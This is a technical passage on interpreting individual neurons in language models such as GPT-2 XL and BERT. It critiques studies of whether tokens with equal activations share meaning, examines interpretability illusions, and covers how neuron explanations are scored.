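But these features are common only from the middle of the model onwards, and Gemma 3 4B has almost none in its earliest layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic. The tests on GPT-2 XL used only its first two layers, so the rise in similarity could be larger in later ones. The rise is slightly larger in layer 1 than in layer 0, but two layers are too few to establish a trend.

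## Whether related tokens share an activation range

The tests so far started with tokens of similar activation and measured how close they are in meaning. In *Intra-neuronal attention within language models*, Pichat and colleagues also tested the reverse, sorting each neuron's top 100 tokens into groups by meaning and checking whether the groups differed in activation. The groups' average activations differed slightly, but their ranges overlapped almost completely. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion, but they measured something rather different.

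### Five semantic groups per neuron

Pichat and colleagues formed the groups in two ways. They used hierarchical clustering, which puts tokens together if their GPT-2 XL embeddings are close, and they had an OpenAI language model sort the tokens (the paper names both GPT-4 and GPT-4o). A language model can probably recognise a fragment such as "kinderg" more easily than clustering can, but its groups depend on the prompt.

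They then applied the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks a neuron's tokens by activation and checks whether the groups' average ranks differ more than chance would explain. They required at least six tokens in every group, which left about a third of the neurons in each layer.

| Result | Clustering, layer 0 | Clustering, layer 1 | Language model, layer 0 | Language model, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
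| Neurons tested | 2,194 | 2,192 | 2,316 | 1,942 |
| Neurons whose groups differ significantly | 21% | 31% | 18% | 30% |
| Mean activation of the lowest group | 1.71 | 1.83 | 1.74 | 1.81 |
| Mean activation of the highest group | 1.95 | 2.35 | 2.02 | 2.40 |
| Difference between them in standard deviations | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.09 |
| Neurons where the lowest and highest groups differ significantly | 14% | 22% | 12% | 23% |

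If meaning and activation were unrelated, about 5 per cent of neurons would have significantly different groups. The actual shares are roughly four to six times as high. They are similar for both ways of forming groups, so the result probably doesn't depend on a peculiarity of the embeddings.

Still, a weak relationship could produce these shares of significant neurons. If the groups are equal in size and the relationship is equally strong in every neuron, a token's group would need to explain only about 2.5 per cent of the variation in activation rank for 21 per cent of neurons to reach significance, and about 4 per cent of the variation for 31 per cent of neurons to do so. A strong relationship in a few neurons and none in the rest could give the same result.

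As in the earlier tests, different forms of the same word may explain some of the result, because the test counts each form as independent evidence.

Both methods also produce five groups regardless of how many kinds of token a neuron's list contains. If it contains only two kinds, some groups will be arbitrary divisions of the same kind, which makes a real difference harder to detect. A neuron with 97 place names and three unrelated fragments would probably be excluded, because the fragments would form a group that is too small. The results may not hold for the two thirds of neurons that were excluded.

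### Differences created by sorting

The lowest and highest groups differ by 0.82 to 1.09 standard deviations, but some difference is expected because Pichat and colleagues numbered the groups by their mean activation. The first group is therefore always the lowest and the fifth the highest, and random groups numbered this way would also differ.

The mean of 20 randomly chosen tokens has a standard error of 1/√20, or 0.22 standard deviations. The highest of five draws from a bell curve is on average 2.33 standard deviations above the lowest, so the expected difference between the lowest and highest of five random groups is

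2.33 / √20 = 0.52

This is nearly two thirds of the difference reported for clustering in layer 0, and about half of the largest difference in the table.

Unequal groups further raise the difference expected by chance, because the means of small groups vary more. With groups of 40, 24, 18, 11 and 7 tokens, the expected difference is about 0.62. With one group of 76 and four of 6, the most extreme split the six-token minimum allows, it is about 0.86. Few neurons are likely to have groups this unequal, but the study does not report group sizes, so 0.52 is best treated as a lower bound.

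A weak real relationship would slightly increase the expected difference between the lowest and highest of five equal groups, from 0.52 to about 0.67 if group membership accounts for 2.5 per cent of the variation, or to about 0.73 if it accounts for 4 per cent. The reported differences are larger than both estimates, perhaps because the groups are unequal or because the relationship is much stronger in some neurons than in others.

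The significance tests are better evidence than the size of the differences. When Pichat and colleagues compared the groups in pairs, they used a stricter threshold because there were ten possible comparisons. With that threshold, the lowest and highest groups should differ significantly by chance in at most about 5 per cent of neurons, even though the groups are sorted. They differ significantly in 12 to 23 per cent.

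They also found that the two highest groups are further apart than the two lowest. With clustering in layer 0, the gaps are 0.096 and 0.051, and in layer 1 they are 0.214 and 0.106. They conclude that neurons distinguish semantic groups better at higher activations. But activations are more spread out at the top of a neuron's list, so a single very strong token can raise its group's mean a lot. Measured in standard deviations, the gaps are much closer in size, at 0.28 and 0.24 in layer 0 and 0.34 and 0.26 in layer 1.

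The gaps between the middle groups are smaller, but sorting random groups also produces this pattern. When five random draws from a normal distribution are sorted, the outer gaps are on average about 35 per cent wider than the inner ones.

### Overlap between the groups

Two groups can have different mean activations but cover almost the same range. To measure this overlap, Pichat and colleagues counted how many of the neuron's tokens, from any group, fell within the activation range of each of the language model's groups. They divided this count by the size of the group whose range they used. A ratio of 1 means no other group has tokens in that range.

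The average ratios are 4.9 to 5.1 in layer 0 and 4.5 to 4.7 in layer 1. The overlap is statistically significant for nearly every group, but only compared with no overlap, so random groups would pass the same test.

If we draw 20 tokens at random from a ranking of 100, the lowest will be at about rank 5 and the highest at about rank 96. The expected number of tokens in that range, including both ends, is

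19 × 101/21 + 1 = 92.4

Dividing by 20 gives a ratio of 4.6. The groups therefore overlap about as much as random groups of equal size would.

This ratio also depends on group size. A random group of 7 tokens has a range containing about 77 of the 100 tokens, so its ratio is about 11. Random groups of 40, 24, 18, 11 and 7 tokens would have an average ratio of about 6.0, which is higher than the study found.

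The overlap and the differences in mean activation together suggest some relationship between meaning and activation, whether the language model's groups were about equal in size or very unequal. If they were about equal, chance explains the overlap, but it explains a difference of only about 0.52 standard deviations between the lowest and highest groups, and the observed differences were 0.90 and 1.09. If they were very unequal, chance explains more of those differences, but the groups overlap less than random ones would.

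A single token can greatly widen a group's range when the range is based on the lowest and highest activations. If 19 tokens in a group have activations between 2.8 and 3.0 and the last has 1.2, the group's range may cover most of the list. But the means also imply that the groups overlap heavily. The two most different groups on each neuron have means 0.82 or 1.09 standard deviations apart, depending on the neuron, and sorting has exaggerated these differences. Two bell curves of equal width share 68 per cent of their area when their means are 0.82 standard deviations apart, and 58 per cent at 1.09. Groups next to each other in the order share 86 to 93 per cent.

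So a token's semantic group gives little information about its activation within the top 100. Pichat and colleagues call the relationship "tenuous" and limit it to very high activations, which fits their finding that tokens in the top quarter of the list are the most similar in meaning.

### Separate ranges for labelled texts

Haider and colleagues used five datasets of texts that people had already sorted into classes. Two contain film reviews, sorted into positive and negative. The other three are sorted by emotion (six classes), news topic (four) and category of encyclopaedia article (14). The researchers recorded activations in BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, and compared how each neuron's activations were distributed for different classes.

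They report that each class's activations on a neuron follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, with limited overlap between classes. They use "neuron" to mean one entry in the vector that a layer passes to the next, whereas Pichat and colleagues studied neurons inside the feed-forward layers.

The bell shape is well supported. The distributions are almost symmetrical, and their average kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is between 3.0 and 4.0 in GPT-2 and Llama, compared with 3 for a true bell curve. But the shape of each distribution has no bearing on how far apart they are. The evidence for separation comes from comparing pairs of classes:

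| Model | Dataset | Comparisons with less than 25% overlap | Comparisons with more than 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Encyclopaedia | 86% | 4% |
| BERT | Emotions | 56% | 12% |
| BERT | News | 52% | 13% |
| GPT-2 | Encyclopaedia | 67% | 9% |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 22% | 26% |
| GPT-2 | News | 23% | 24% |
| Llama | Encyclopaedia | 27% | 24% |
| Llama | Emotions | 4% | 42% |
| Llama | News | 18% | 28% |

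The phrase "limited overlap" fits BERT but not Llama, where the activation distributions for emotions overlap by more than half in about three quarters of the comparisons. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the ranges partly overlap and that their method can't completely separate the concepts on a polysemantic neuron.

They calculated overlap from the AUROC, the probability that a random text from one class has a higher activation than a random text from the other. The AUROC is 0.5 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If overlap falls linearly from 100 per cent to zero between these values, an overlap below 25 per cent means an AUROC above 0.875. For bell curves, this corresponds to means more than 1.6 standard deviations apart.

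On the same scale, the lowest and highest semantic groups among GPT-2 XL's top-100 tokens overlap by 44 to 56 per cent, and adjacent groups overlap by more than 80 per cent. This overlap is more like that of emotions in Llama than that of encyclopaedia categories in BERT.

Haider and colleagues also tested whether the ranges affect the models' predictions. They defined a class's range as 2.5 standard deviations on either side of its mean, and compared zeroing a neuron only when its activation fell within that range with zeroing it all the time. They did this for 50 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 and 30 per cent in Llama.

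For news topics in GPT-2, both methods removed most of the model's accuracy on the target class (85 percentage points with ranges and 87 with whole neurons). Accuracy on the other classes fell by 6 points with ranges and 16 with whole neurons. For encyclopaedia categories in Llama, both methods reduced accuracy on the target class by about 99 points, and accuracy on the other classes fell by 66 points with ranges and 91 with whole neurons. Llama's perplexity on ordinary text (lower means better predictions) rose from 7.0 to 8.0 with the news ranges and to 12.8 with whole neurons.

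The ranges can still overlap even though the losses are smaller. If two bell curves have equal widths and means 1.63 standard deviations apart, 81 per cent of the second class's activations lie within 2.5 standard deviations of the first class's mean, but the overlap by the paper's measure is only about 25 per cent. Such overlap may be why removing one class's range from Llama reduced its accuracy on the other classes so much.

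### Reasons for the different results

Much of the difference probably comes from where Haider and colleagues measured activation. In GPT-2 and Llama, they measured it at the position where the model was about to predict the class, and in BERT, at a special token that the model uses to classify the whole text. Their main results come from the next-to-last layer, where the model needs to have largely identified the class to predict it correctly. A neuron in that layer can activate differently for sports and business articles even if it hardly responds to the individual words "goal" and "profit".

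Training may have increased the separation. BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 had additional training on the classification tasks, whereas Llama received only a few examples in its prompt. Llama has the most overlap, even though Haider and colleagues kept only the texts that it classified correctly. The models differ in other ways too, so the difference in overlap may have another cause.

Pichat and colleagues, by contrast, used each token's mean activation, which would hide any separation that depends on the surrounding text.

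Haider and colleagues plotted activations for news topics in all 12 layers of GPT-2, using six neurons per layer. In the early layers, each class had a bell-shaped distribution, but the classes overlapped heavily. Distinct ranges began to appear around layers 5 and 6 and became clearer in later layers. This agrees with the results for GPT-2 XL's first two layers.

The separation between classes also depends on the neuron. Haider and colleagues ranked neurons by their mean absolute activation for a class and found the clearest separation among the highest-ranked ones, with some exceptions. In GPT-2, two neurons ranked in the top 5 per cent for all four news topics, but the topics' activation distributions were partly separate on one neuron and overlapped completely on the other.

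Bell-shaped distributions may not carry over from the entries that Haider and colleagues studied to the neurons in feed-forward layers. GELU's output can't be lower than about −0.17, a limit those entries don't have, so a feed-forward neuron's activations will be bunched near zero for any class that seldom activates it.

Their classes are also much broader than the kinds of token one might look for in a neuron's top 100. To test finer distinctions, they repeated the intervention in Llama with pronouns, punctuation marks, brackets and verb forms. Removing only the activation range for "they" reduced accuracy on "they" by 61 points and on other pronouns by 9, while removing whole neurons reduced accuracy by 50 and 40 points, respectively. This suggests that some distinctions between individual words also involve different activation ranges, but they didn't report how much these ranges overlap.

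Texts from the same class may also have different activations. One of Llama's neurons is associated with science and technology news. Articles near the middle of that class's range were mostly about computer chips. Those at the top included articles about Wi-Fi subscriptions and a mobile phone deal, and those at the bottom included one about genetically altered mice that could run for hours. Haider and colleagues interpret this as a gradual shift in meaning across the neuron's activation range, towards business at one end and world news and sports at the other. However, they used a language model, Gemini Pro, to identify the themes and told it where in the range the texts came from, which may have influenced its answers.

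A more direct comparison would use GPT-2 XL's feed-forward neurons at several depths, with labelled occurrences of tokens instead of averages. Researchers could calculate the AUROC for every pair of labels and repeat the calculation with shuffled labels. If the real labels gave clearly more separation than the shuffled labels in later layers but not in early layers, depth would be a good explanation for the different results.

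*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), a later study of how neurons respond to programming concepts such as the for loop, offers some advice on designing such a test. It separates the texts shown to the model from the calculation that turns activations into a score. It also measures each neuron's usual behaviour at each kind of position in ordinary code. Without this baseline, a neuron that responds to any opening bracket could appear to respond to loops.

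Context can also carry a concept from one token to another. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), which studies directions in the model's vector space instead of single neurons, compares tokens labelled with a concept to tokens that lack it. It takes the second group only from texts that don't contain the concept at all, because attention may have passed information about the concept to neighbouring tokens. Its main claim is that reliable signals of a concept are concentrated in the tail of the activation distribution. This fits the finding that the tokens that activate GPT-2 XL's neurons most strongly are the most similar.

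### Explaining each activation range

If different activation ranges have different meanings, a neuron may need several explanations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) develops this idea for image models. Earlier methods explained only the top 0.5 per cent of a neuron's activations. The paper extends them by dividing all non-zero activations into clusters and finding a separate logical formula for each cluster's range.

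The method uses images in which people have labelled regions as sky, blue, plane and so on. For each range, it searches for a combination of labels that best matches the parts where the neuron's activation is in that range. The score is the area the two have in common divided by the total area they cover. If the activation is in the range at 40 pixels, "sky" covers 60 pixels, and 30 pixels are in both areas, the score is 30/70, or about 0.43.

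La Rosa and colleagues report "progressive specialization" across ranges and "unspecialized activations". *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), which uses the same method, describes a cluster of activations that gets nearly the same labels on most neurons. These labels are often combinations of colours and backgrounds, such as "Sky OR Blue". The neurons are active in this range in almost every image that contains the labelled features, so the label does little to distinguish one neuron from another.

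Lower activations can still matter to the model's output. In the 2024 work, changes to the predictions were similar whether they involved only the highest activations or the ranges found by clustering.

Even when each range has its own formula, the tokens within a range may be unrelated. For example, "Monday OR copper" could describe a range perfectly. La Rosa and colleagues also warn that longer formulas can raise the score artificially, since each added label gives the formula another chance to match. For language models, it would therefore be useful to compare the formulas for real ranges with formulas of the same length for randomly chosen tokens.

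## Reading a neuron's tokens by hand

Averages over thousands of neurons reveal little about the tokens that activate a single neuron. In their October 2024 paper, Pichat and colleagues print some tokens and activations for 18 neurons, mostly to illustrate that tokens with similar activations can have very different meanings. Some of these tokens are of unrelated kinds, but others look unrelated only because one is incomplete or because the neuron responds to something other than meaning.

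### Sweets, alcohol and countries

Neuron 113 in layer 1 has 19 equal-activation pairs. "Tobacco" and "Croatia" both have an activation of about 2.00, and "Denmark" and "vanilla" both have about 2.25. Pichat and colleagues present the pairs as widely disparate in meaning, which is true of these two. But the 19 pairs contain 34 different tokens, and 28 of them fit easily into two groups:

| Activation | Alcohol, tobacco, food and flavours | Countries and other places | Neither |
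|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40–1.55 | ecake, drinkers, rye, pubs, gluten, Rye, cocoa | | compr, Cinderella, Vi, Gentleman |
| 1.66–1.81 | alcohol, sweets, alcoholism, nicotine, isky, caramel, narc, Vanilla, sweetness | Hungary, Uzbek | mildly, Presbyter |
| 2.00–2.25 | tobacco, whiskey, Tobacco, vanilla | Croatia, tizerland, Denmark, Switzerland | |
| 2.62 | | Finland, Sard | |

(The fragment "ecake" is probably the end of "cheesecake", "isky" the end of "whisky", "narc" the start of "narcotics" and "Sard" the start of "Sardinia".)

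Each group is coherent, but both groups occur at activations between 1.70 and 2.25, so a token's activation in that range doesn't reveal its group. Nine of the 19 pairs match two tokens from the same group, such as "alcoholism" with "nicotine" at 1.68 and "whiskey" with "Tobacco" at 2.15. Four combine a place with a token from the other group, and six contain a token that fits neither. Random pairing of the 28 sorted tokens would match two from the same group about 58 per cent of the time. That would give 7.5 matches among the 13 pairs in which both tokens fit a group, compared with the actual nine. Pairing tokens by equal activation is therefore not much better than chance at matching their groups here.

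The places do have higher activations overall, with an average of 2.15 compared with 1.72 for the other group, and no place has an activation below 1.70. However, the paper prints only the tokens that have an equal neighbour, so the other 66 tokens on the list could change this result.

Comparing only neighbours also misses some matches. "Denmark", "vanilla" and "Switzerland" appear in that order, all with activations of about 2.25. The study compares "Denmark" with "vanilla" and "vanilla" with "Switzerland", but never the two countries with each other. If k tokens have the same activation, they form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, of which only k − 1 are neighbours. Leaving out the other pairs shouldn't bias the averages much, since the order of such tokens is more or less arbitrary, but it can mislead someone who reads a single list.

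A single label for both groups, such as products and countries in trade statistics, is hard to refute because it comes from the same tokens it is supposed to explain. OpenAI acknowledges that a neuron could represent a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. The token list doesn't show whether neuron 113 represents one such concept or two ordinary ones. It would help to know, for example, whether "tobacco" activates the neuron more in texts about exports than in texts about smoking.

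### Verbs that look like semantic breaks

Neuron 16 in layer 0 shows the opposite. Its ten supposed semantic breaks combine fragments with complete words, such as "behaves" with "adop" at 2.87 and "convin" with "begins" at 3.24. The ten complete words are all third-person singular verbs, and "Doesn" is the start of one. The other six tokens are the beginnings of verbs, so all 17 could belong to one grammatical category.

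How GPT-2 splits words may explain the fragments. If "overwhelmed" and "overwhelming" have their own tokens, "overwhel" will appear as a separate token mainly in less common forms, such as "overwhelms". The neuron would then respond to third-person verbs throughout, including those that GPT-2 splits. Counting which tokens follow each fragment in ordinary text would test this.

Tokens can therefore share a property even when their cosine similarity is low. But the property here is grammatical, and "listens" and "opens" are hardly similar in meaning. A neuron can have a clear interpretation even if the tokens that activate it most strongly are not semantically similar.

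Neuron 163 in layer 1 supports much weaker conclusions. "Library" (2.09) comes just before "kinderg" (2.11), which comes just before "menu". A reader can infer that the three tokens have nearly the same mean activation, and that the embedding of "kinderg" is unlike the other two. The paper doesn't give the cosine similarity between "Library" and "menu", so a reader can't conclude that those two are dissimilar. The supposed breaks also don't establish that the neuron is polysemantic, because both involve "kinderg" and its unusual embedding alone could account for them.

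It's also easy to invent connections. Libraries and kindergartens are public institutions, kindergartens have lunch menus, and "Library" and "menu" are both common words in software. Three tokens out of 100, chosen for their low cosines, are too few to decide between these explanations. The other low outliers that the paper prints for layer 1 don't settle it for their neurons either. They are eight pairs, such as "exposures" with "camoufl" and "quar" with "valuable", and each contains a word fragment.

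### Pairs that count against the paper's reading

Pichat and colleagues' appendix lists all the equal-activation pairs for neurons 0 to 3 in each layer. Because a neuron's number is arbitrary, these eight neurons are nearly as good as a random sample. The researchers may have picked neuron 113, by contrast, because it illustrates their point well.

Neuron 2 in layer 1 responds to many words for people in charge. Token pairs with equal activation include "Sergeant" and "captains" (2.92), "Strateg" and "strategy" (2.91), and "management" and "coach" (2.94). The connection may be less obvious for "Guardiola" and "councillor" (2.54) or "Wenger" and "Chef" (2.66), but Guardiola and Wenger are football managers and a chef runs a kitchen. The neuron also responds to words related to shouting and computer logs, such as "yells", "cmd" and "Msg", so "people in charge" doesn't describe all of its tokens.

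Neuron 3 in layer 1 activates on tokens related to sound, replies and adjustment. Its equal-activation pairs include "speakers" with "voice" (2.24) and "answers" with "responses" (2.19). Pichat and colleagues list "soften" with "loudspe" (2.31) among the pairs with low cosines, but the two seem related, since "loudspe" is probably the start of "loudspeaker" and one can soften a sound. Readers would disagree about whether "softened" and "loud" (2.12), which are close to opposites, are similar.

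On neuron 0 in layer 0, nearly half the tokens begin with the letter M. "Meyer" and "Manson" both have an activation of 2.45, and the list also contains "Memphis", "Munich", "Melbourne" and "MSG". Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in other GPT-2 models that activate mainly on an individual letter and secondarily on tokens beginning with it, and this neuron may be of the same kind. But many of the other tokens, including "WordPress", "uploads", "threads" and "archives", are words one might find on a web page. "Memphis" and "thread" have the same activation (1.73), although "Memphis" seems to be there for its spelling and "thread" for its meaning.

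On three of the eight neurons, the most similar successive pair has equal activation: "Roberto" with "Juan", "Mansion" with "antes", and "ick" with "atts". Of the 792 successive pairs across the eight neurons, 326 have equal activation, so if similarity and equal activation were unrelated, chance alone would give about 3.3 such neurons, close to the three observed.

Only "Roberto" and "Juan" are obviously related. "Ick" and "atts" have a cosine of 0.71 but no clear relation in meaning, so cosines can be misleadingly high as well as low.

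### Patterns that change with the dataset

A person who reads a list of tokens will often find a pattern, but the pattern may not describe what the neuron does. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied this with four collections of text: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT and took the final layer's vector for a special token that represents the whole sentence. They call each of the 768 entries in this vector a neuron, so their neurons differ from the feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 XL.

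On the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. On the question-answering dataset, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Each set of sentences suggests a clear interpretation, but the three interpretations have nothing in common.

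To see how general this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the sentences that most activated a randomly chosen neuron, the sentences furthest along a random direction in the vector space, or random sentences. Two annotators read each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not whether its sentences were random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one found a pattern |
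|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Each neuron had about 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four datasets. This average may come from very few neurons. The paper's counts for the separate datasets add up to 25, so the 25 "neurons" could be 25 sets of sentences from a smaller number of neurons.

The result for random directions is more worrying, because annotators found patterns in them about as often as in neurons, even though the directions didn't come from training. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that a convincing description doesn't distinguish a neuron from a random direction in this setting, and notes that the BERT paper gives no confidence intervals. With these sample sizes, the standard error of the difference between 80 and 82 per cent is about 10 percentage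 points. Neurons could therefore be moderately easier or harder to interpret than random directions, but sentences selected using either are far more likely to contain a pattern than random sentences are.

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each dataset covers a narrow part of the language. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its vector, so the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly in different datasets come from different regions of the vector space. When the researchers compared the top ten sentences from two datasets on the same neuron, the activation ranges still overlapped in 38 per cent of cases. Sentences with similar activation on one neuron can therefore have different subjects.

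The second cause is that similar sentences have similar vectors. If one sentence about songs is far along some direction, its neighbours probably are too, so they will appear on the same list even if the direction has nothing to do with songs. In support of this, the researchers found that when annotators had seen a pattern in the sentences furthest along a direction, those sentences were more likely to be about as similar to one another as to their nearest neighbours. The difference was significant, but it doesn't establish the researchers' stronger conclusion that patterns come primarily from clusters of similar sentences.

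Unusual sentences add to the problem. The 1 per cent of Quora questions that were furthest from the rest made up 48 per cent of the entries in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one question about a rap lyric appeared in 56 of the lists. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed these outliers, so they can't be its only cause.

The third cause is the annotators. The most sceptical of the six reported 0.56 patterns per set on average, and the most generous 1.6.

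Some patterns did hold across datasets. The researchers divided each neuron's activations into fifths and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. It did so in all four datasets for 1.9 per cent of neuron-word pairs, most often for quotation marks and common words such as "can" and "is". Reading a handful of the sentences that activate a neuron most is a poor way to find these trends.

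The first cause is less likely to affect the lists for GPT-2 XL, because they rank tokens from the whole vocabulary by their average activation over varied web text. But the second cause could apply to neuron 113. If the names of countries have similar vectors, a random direction that has one of them in its top 100 will probably have several. So two coherent groups on a list are not enough to show that the neuron learned to detect either.

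### What later work adds

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) suggests that the illusion also arises because researchers look only at strongly activating inputs. For neuron 221, they would see that the Quora questions that activate it most strongly are about songs, but they wouldn't see whether most other questions about songs leave it inactive.

In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) give two reasons why their work may avoid the problem. They study neurons whose output weights promote one particular next token, and these neurons probably behave more consistently than neurons in general. They also use the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets. Each of the 50 sets of strongly activating texts they checked came from at least two of those datasets, and 36 came from four or more.

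This makes a pattern less likely to reflect a single narrow source. But Neo and colleagues didn't test whether each pattern appears separately in every dataset, and they acknowledge that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reaches its highest activations only in particular contexts.

### Properties that depend on context

For some neurons, even a complete and accurate token list would be misleading. One example is the neuron for hypothetical "had" that Pichat and colleagues attribute to OpenAI. A list can't show that this neuron activates on "had" in "had she known" but not in "she had a dog".

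Anyone can examine a similar neuron, neuron 2841 in layer 6 of GPT-2 small, on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the neurons and features of language models. A user describes it as responding to "had", "should" and "were" when they mean the same as "if". GPT-4 Turbo's description mentions conditional statements and hypothetical situations. Neither description has a score on the site, so both are hypotheses. If they are right, a reader who saw only the three tokens would probably write "auxiliary verbs" and miss that the neuron responds to their conditional use.

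Some sparse autoencoder features also respond this way. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes one that activates most strongly on "have" after "would", and more weakly on "would be" and "could have". Adding the feature to the model's computation made the model's answers more hypothetical, even for a factual prompt about photosynthesis. This effect is better evidence for the interpretation than a list of tokens.

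Other neurons' activations depend on the token likely to come next. In *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, Miller and Neo (2023) looked for neurons that help the model predict "an". Many unrelated words can come before "an", so a list of the tokens on which such a neuron activates would look random. Neo and colleagues describe a neuron that promotes "go" and activates strongly on a text ending in "can come and", although the neuron has little to do with "and" in most other sentences.

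They also found that different contexts can activate the same neuron through different attention heads, the separate parts of an attention layer. For a neuron that promotes "number", one head contributes when the text is about rankings ("peaked at number one") and another when it is about identification ("passport number"). Equal activation on this neuron could therefore come from two unrelated uses of the same word.

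One of the first-layer neurons in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. If it responds to the surrounding text as a whole, the same token could activate it strongly in a British newspaper and weakly in an American one, and the token's average activation would depend on the dataset's mix of the two. The problem may be greater in the middle layers, where *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2023) reports neurons that seem dedicated to broad features of the context.

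By contrast, token lists work well for what Gurnee and colleagues call unigram neurons, which activate almost only when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. These were the most common type among the neurons they found in several GPT-2 models. Even so, some of these neurons respond differently depending on whether the same letters form a whole word, the beginning of a word or its middle.

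### A procedure for case studies

Reading individual neurons is still useful, since it was the tokens themselves that revealed the verbs on neuron 16. The following steps would make the results more reliable:

1. Choose the neurons at random before looking at any tokens, and report all of them. If a property is absent from 50 randomly chosen neurons, one can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 6 per cent of the neurons have it. A striking example that someone found by searching gives no such estimate.

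2. Collect whole contexts, with the activation of each occurrence. For "tobacco" on neuron 113, this would show whether the activation is always close to its mean of 2.00 or varies with the subject. It would also show how fragments continue, so that readers don't have to guess whether "Sard" is an island or a fish.

3. Use several datasets and compare texts with the same activation in each. The ten strongest texts in two datasets may have very different activations, in which case a change of subject could reflect a change of level. Write the description from one dataset and check it on the others.

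4. Sample several activation levels, including weak ones. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) describes a neuron in Pythia-12B that responds mainly to phrases such as "for example" only when its activation is above 5. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) gives another reason, citing evidence that explanations based only on the highest activations are easy to manipulate. To study equal activation, take a narrow range at each level and look for a property that its texts share and texts at other levels lack.

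5. Give the texts to at least two readers who don't know which neuron, dataset or activation level they come from. The readers should write their descriptions independently and list the examples that don't fit. It should also be acceptable to report two patterns or none. On neuron 113, a reader who had to give a single label would have to ignore one group or invent a connection between the two.

6. Mix in control lists that look the same as the real ones. Random tokens with similar frequencies and a similar share of fragments show how often readers find patterns by chance. The strongest tokens for random directions show how often patterns come from the arrangement of the vectors. Every reader should see both real and control lists, because some people find patterns much more readily than others. With 50 neurons and 50 random directions, a difference between 80 and 60 per cent would be just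 over two standard errors, so smaller differences would require more lists.

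## Testing whether an interpretation of a neuron is right

Even a careful description of a neuron is only a hypothesis about which texts activate it. Researchers can test it by checking its predictions on texts that weren't used to write it. Unrelated tokens with equal activation are a particular problem, because a description that names one kind of token can't account for the others.

### Predicting activations from an explanation

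In OpenAI's 2023 method, GPT-4 writes an explanation of a neuron from the five texts that activate it most strongly. A simulator, also GPT-4, is then given only the explanation and a new text, and predicts each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. Each prediction is an average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the simulator assigns to each (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

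For example, suppose a neuron responds equally to days and metals, and the explanation is "days of the week":

| | Copper | prices | rose | on | Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The averages are 1.2 and 2. To get the correlation, subtract each row's average from its values, multiply the two results for each token and add up the products, which gives 18. The squared differences from the average add up to 10.8 for the actual activations and 80 for the predictions, so the score is

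18 / √(10.8 × 80) = 0.61

The explanation "days of the week and metals" would score 1. Correlation does not depend on scale, so the score would be 1 even though the simulator predicts 10 where the actual activation is 3.

### Scores for GPT-2 XL

More than 1,000 of OpenAI's explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number that scored at least 0.8 at about 1,700, or 0.6 per cent of the neurons. Choi and colleagues report an average score of 0.151, a correlation so low that the predictions account for only about 2 per cent of the variation in activation.

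The score depends on which texts the simulator is given. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two versions of the test, one with five random texts and one that adds five texts with especially high activations. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report that scores are generally low and decrease in deeper layers, but are more encouraging on mixed texts.

Random texts are a difficult test partly because many neurons are rarely active. If a neuron is active on one token in 1,000, and these tokens are spread evenly through ordinary text, there is a 73 per cent chance that five random texts of 64 tokens each (320 in total) will not activate it. The actual activations are then all about zero, so the correlation is uninformative. Adding texts with high activations solves this problem, but much of the score then depends on the high activations that the explanation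 was written to fit.

### Explanations that fail at lower activations

The earlier hypothetical neuron has activations of 3.0 for "Monday", 2.6 for "Tuesday", 2.2 for "Thursday", 1.0 for both "Friday" and "copper", and 0.3 for "zinc". A simulator given the explanation "days of the week" predicts 10, the highest possible value, for every day and 0, the lowest, for everything else. The explanation scores 0.98 on a text with the three strongest tokens and three inactive ones, but 0.61 on a text with the three weaker tokens and three inactive ones. In the second text, the simulator predicts 10 for "Friday" and 0 for "copper", although their activations are equal.

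Differences among active tokens had little effect on the score. The explanation scored 0.98 even though the simulator predicted the same value for all three days, whose activations ranged from 2.2 to 3.0. An explanation can therefore score high by separating active tokens from inactive ones, without explaining why two active tokens have equal or different activations.

If the tokens unrelated to the explanation all had lower activations than the related ones, a researcher could keep the explanation and limit it to activations above some threshold. But when "copper" and "Monday" both have an activation of 3.0, no threshold separates them. The researcher must then either include both kinds of token in the explanation or find a property they share.

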